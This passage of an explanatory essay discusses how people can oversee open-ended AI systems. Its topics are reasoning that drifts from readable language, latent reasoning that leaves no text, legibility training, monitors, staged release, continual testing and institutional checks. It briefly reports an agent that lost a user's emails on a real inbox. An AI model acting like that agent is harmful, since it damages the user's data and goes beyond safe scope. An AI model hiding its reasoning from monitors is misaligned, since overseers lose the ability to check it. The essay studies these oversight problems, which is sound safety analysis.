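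Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. If this explains the difference, reasoning will drift most when a system finds new ways to solve problems, which is the aim of open-ended learning. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than imitation-trained copies did, so even a closely related model might not be able to interpret a system's reasoning for people. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one set of problems, and both the models and their readers had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

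Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. It would be easy to conclude that very capable models must become unreadable. But their measure counts any departure from what people write, including making fewer mistakes. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes just as they do but gets it wrong once in a million attempts. Its drift is

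0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.999999) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.000001) ≈ 1.06

If the model improves to one mistake in a trillion, its drift rises to about 2.44, even though all its solutions are still in ordinary English. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much readability they would have to give up in practice.

Some AI systems now do part of their reasoning without producing any text. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra's network can process its own output several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the method to keep Astra's reasoning legible, but several critics were more worried that other companies would take it further. Silver and Sutton predicted that machines would find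 a more efficient medium than human language, and such a large reduction in computing power gives developers a reason to look for one.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. Another is that they mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI avoids rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, so that models have no incentive to make it look good, but it has to supervise many of the messages.

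### Systems that bring people along

Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems whose goal is to teach their observers. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested a modest version of this idea. A "senior" language model solved contest mathematics problems together with a "junior", a fixed copy of the senior from before training. A coin toss decided which model wrote each word. The senior earned a reward only when their joint answer was correct, so it had to reason in a way that the junior could continue.

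The senior became about as good at solving problems alone as a model trained in the usual way. The researchers then had each model take turns with the junior, one step of reasoning at a time. When allowed four attempts at each problem, the senior and junior together kept 99.8% of the senior's solo score, while the other model and the junior kept 94.3% of that model's solo score.

In this experiment, making the reasoning easier to follow did not measurably hurt performance. But Jiao and colleagues caution that the junior might contribute to a correct answer without understanding the senior's reasoning, and a junior model is a poor stand-in for a person. The method might also discourage the most original ideas, because the pair would often fail if the junior couldn't follow them.

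Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network, so it can help even when the system writes nothing readable. Hughes and colleagues say that applying current methods to each new subject would take formidable effort, and they hope to automate the work. An automatic interpreter would have to explain anything the open-ended system invented, and people would need a way to tell whether its explanations were true or only convincing. Pachocki suggests training monitors that use both a model's written reasoning and its internal activity.

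### Steering and retesting

People could also choose which results a search builds on, as visitors to the image-breeding site Picbreeder did. Hughes and colleagues add that the system would have to show people unexpected and possibly important results, because there may be far too many results to inspect. Sheth and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, a DeepMind program that needed about a million attempts to find a better way of packing items into bins. Reviewing each attempt for ten seconds would take a person almost 2,800 hours. A filter that passed on only 1% of the attempts would cut this to 28 hours, but the person would see only what the filter selected.

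Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention by the company's staff. That figure doesn't measure how well the staff understood the work. If they stepped in mainly because agents got stuck, they will probably do so less often as the agents improve.

Sheth and colleagues would also limit how much each artifact can differ from the one before. This would give overseers time to keep up, although many small changes can still add up to a dangerous one. In high-stakes fields, they suggest confining systems to sealed test environments, or restricting their actions in the world, until oversight improves. Developers could then release a system in stages. Yue did much the same by starting with a test inbox, but the agent failed at the next stage because the real inbox was larger. Staged release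 is harder still with an open-ended system, which may have changed by the time it reaches the next stage.

For this reason, Sheth and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as a system runs, with tests that change along with it. This should catch many problems that a single test before release would miss, but some could still get through. If each of 100 successive versions had an independent 1% chance of being dangerous and still passing, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 63%. Tests may also find a problem late, since a system that released 100 artifacts a day would release about 3,000 between monthly checks. Developers may then be able to restore an earlier version of the system, but they can't take back a design that other people have already copied.

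Developers also need a reason to stop when a test goes badly. Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that companies must meet before they continue developing. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until these standards exist, because he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His own company, OpenAI, would have to slow down too, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-serving.

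### Can culture keep a system in check?

Edward Hughes hopes that human culture can help make open-ended systems safer. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) describes a talk in which he said that people aren't afraid of raising children, because education, institutions and norms shape what children become. By the same logic, an open-ended system that took part in human culture might be safer than one isolated in a laboratory. The article adds that this would require visibility, control and aligned incentives, and that nobody can yet guarantee any of them.

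Institutions help people control experts they don't understand. Most patients couldn't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but exams, hospital records and courts can expose a bad surgeon. But these safeguards depend on other surgeons who can judge the work, and a system that had surpassed every human expert would have no human peers to do this. Such a system would also differ from children, who share our instincts, take many years to grow up and can't copy themselves.

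Institutions also change slowly. Hughes and colleagues urge governments to be ready to adapt their rules quickly, and cite David Collingridge's 1980 book on controlling technology. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they find out, they may depend on it too much to change it.

Sheth and colleagues cite reports that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days and that its library of add-ons grew to over 5,400, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling at their recent pace, they would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Congress was struggling to work out how to regulate such a fast-moving technology, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

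Hughes and colleagues accept that people may not be able to foresee every problem, so they want safety measures that get stronger after each failure. That could work for mistakes like Yue's, where some emails were lost and users learned to be more careful with permissions. It would not help if the first serious failure were irreversible.
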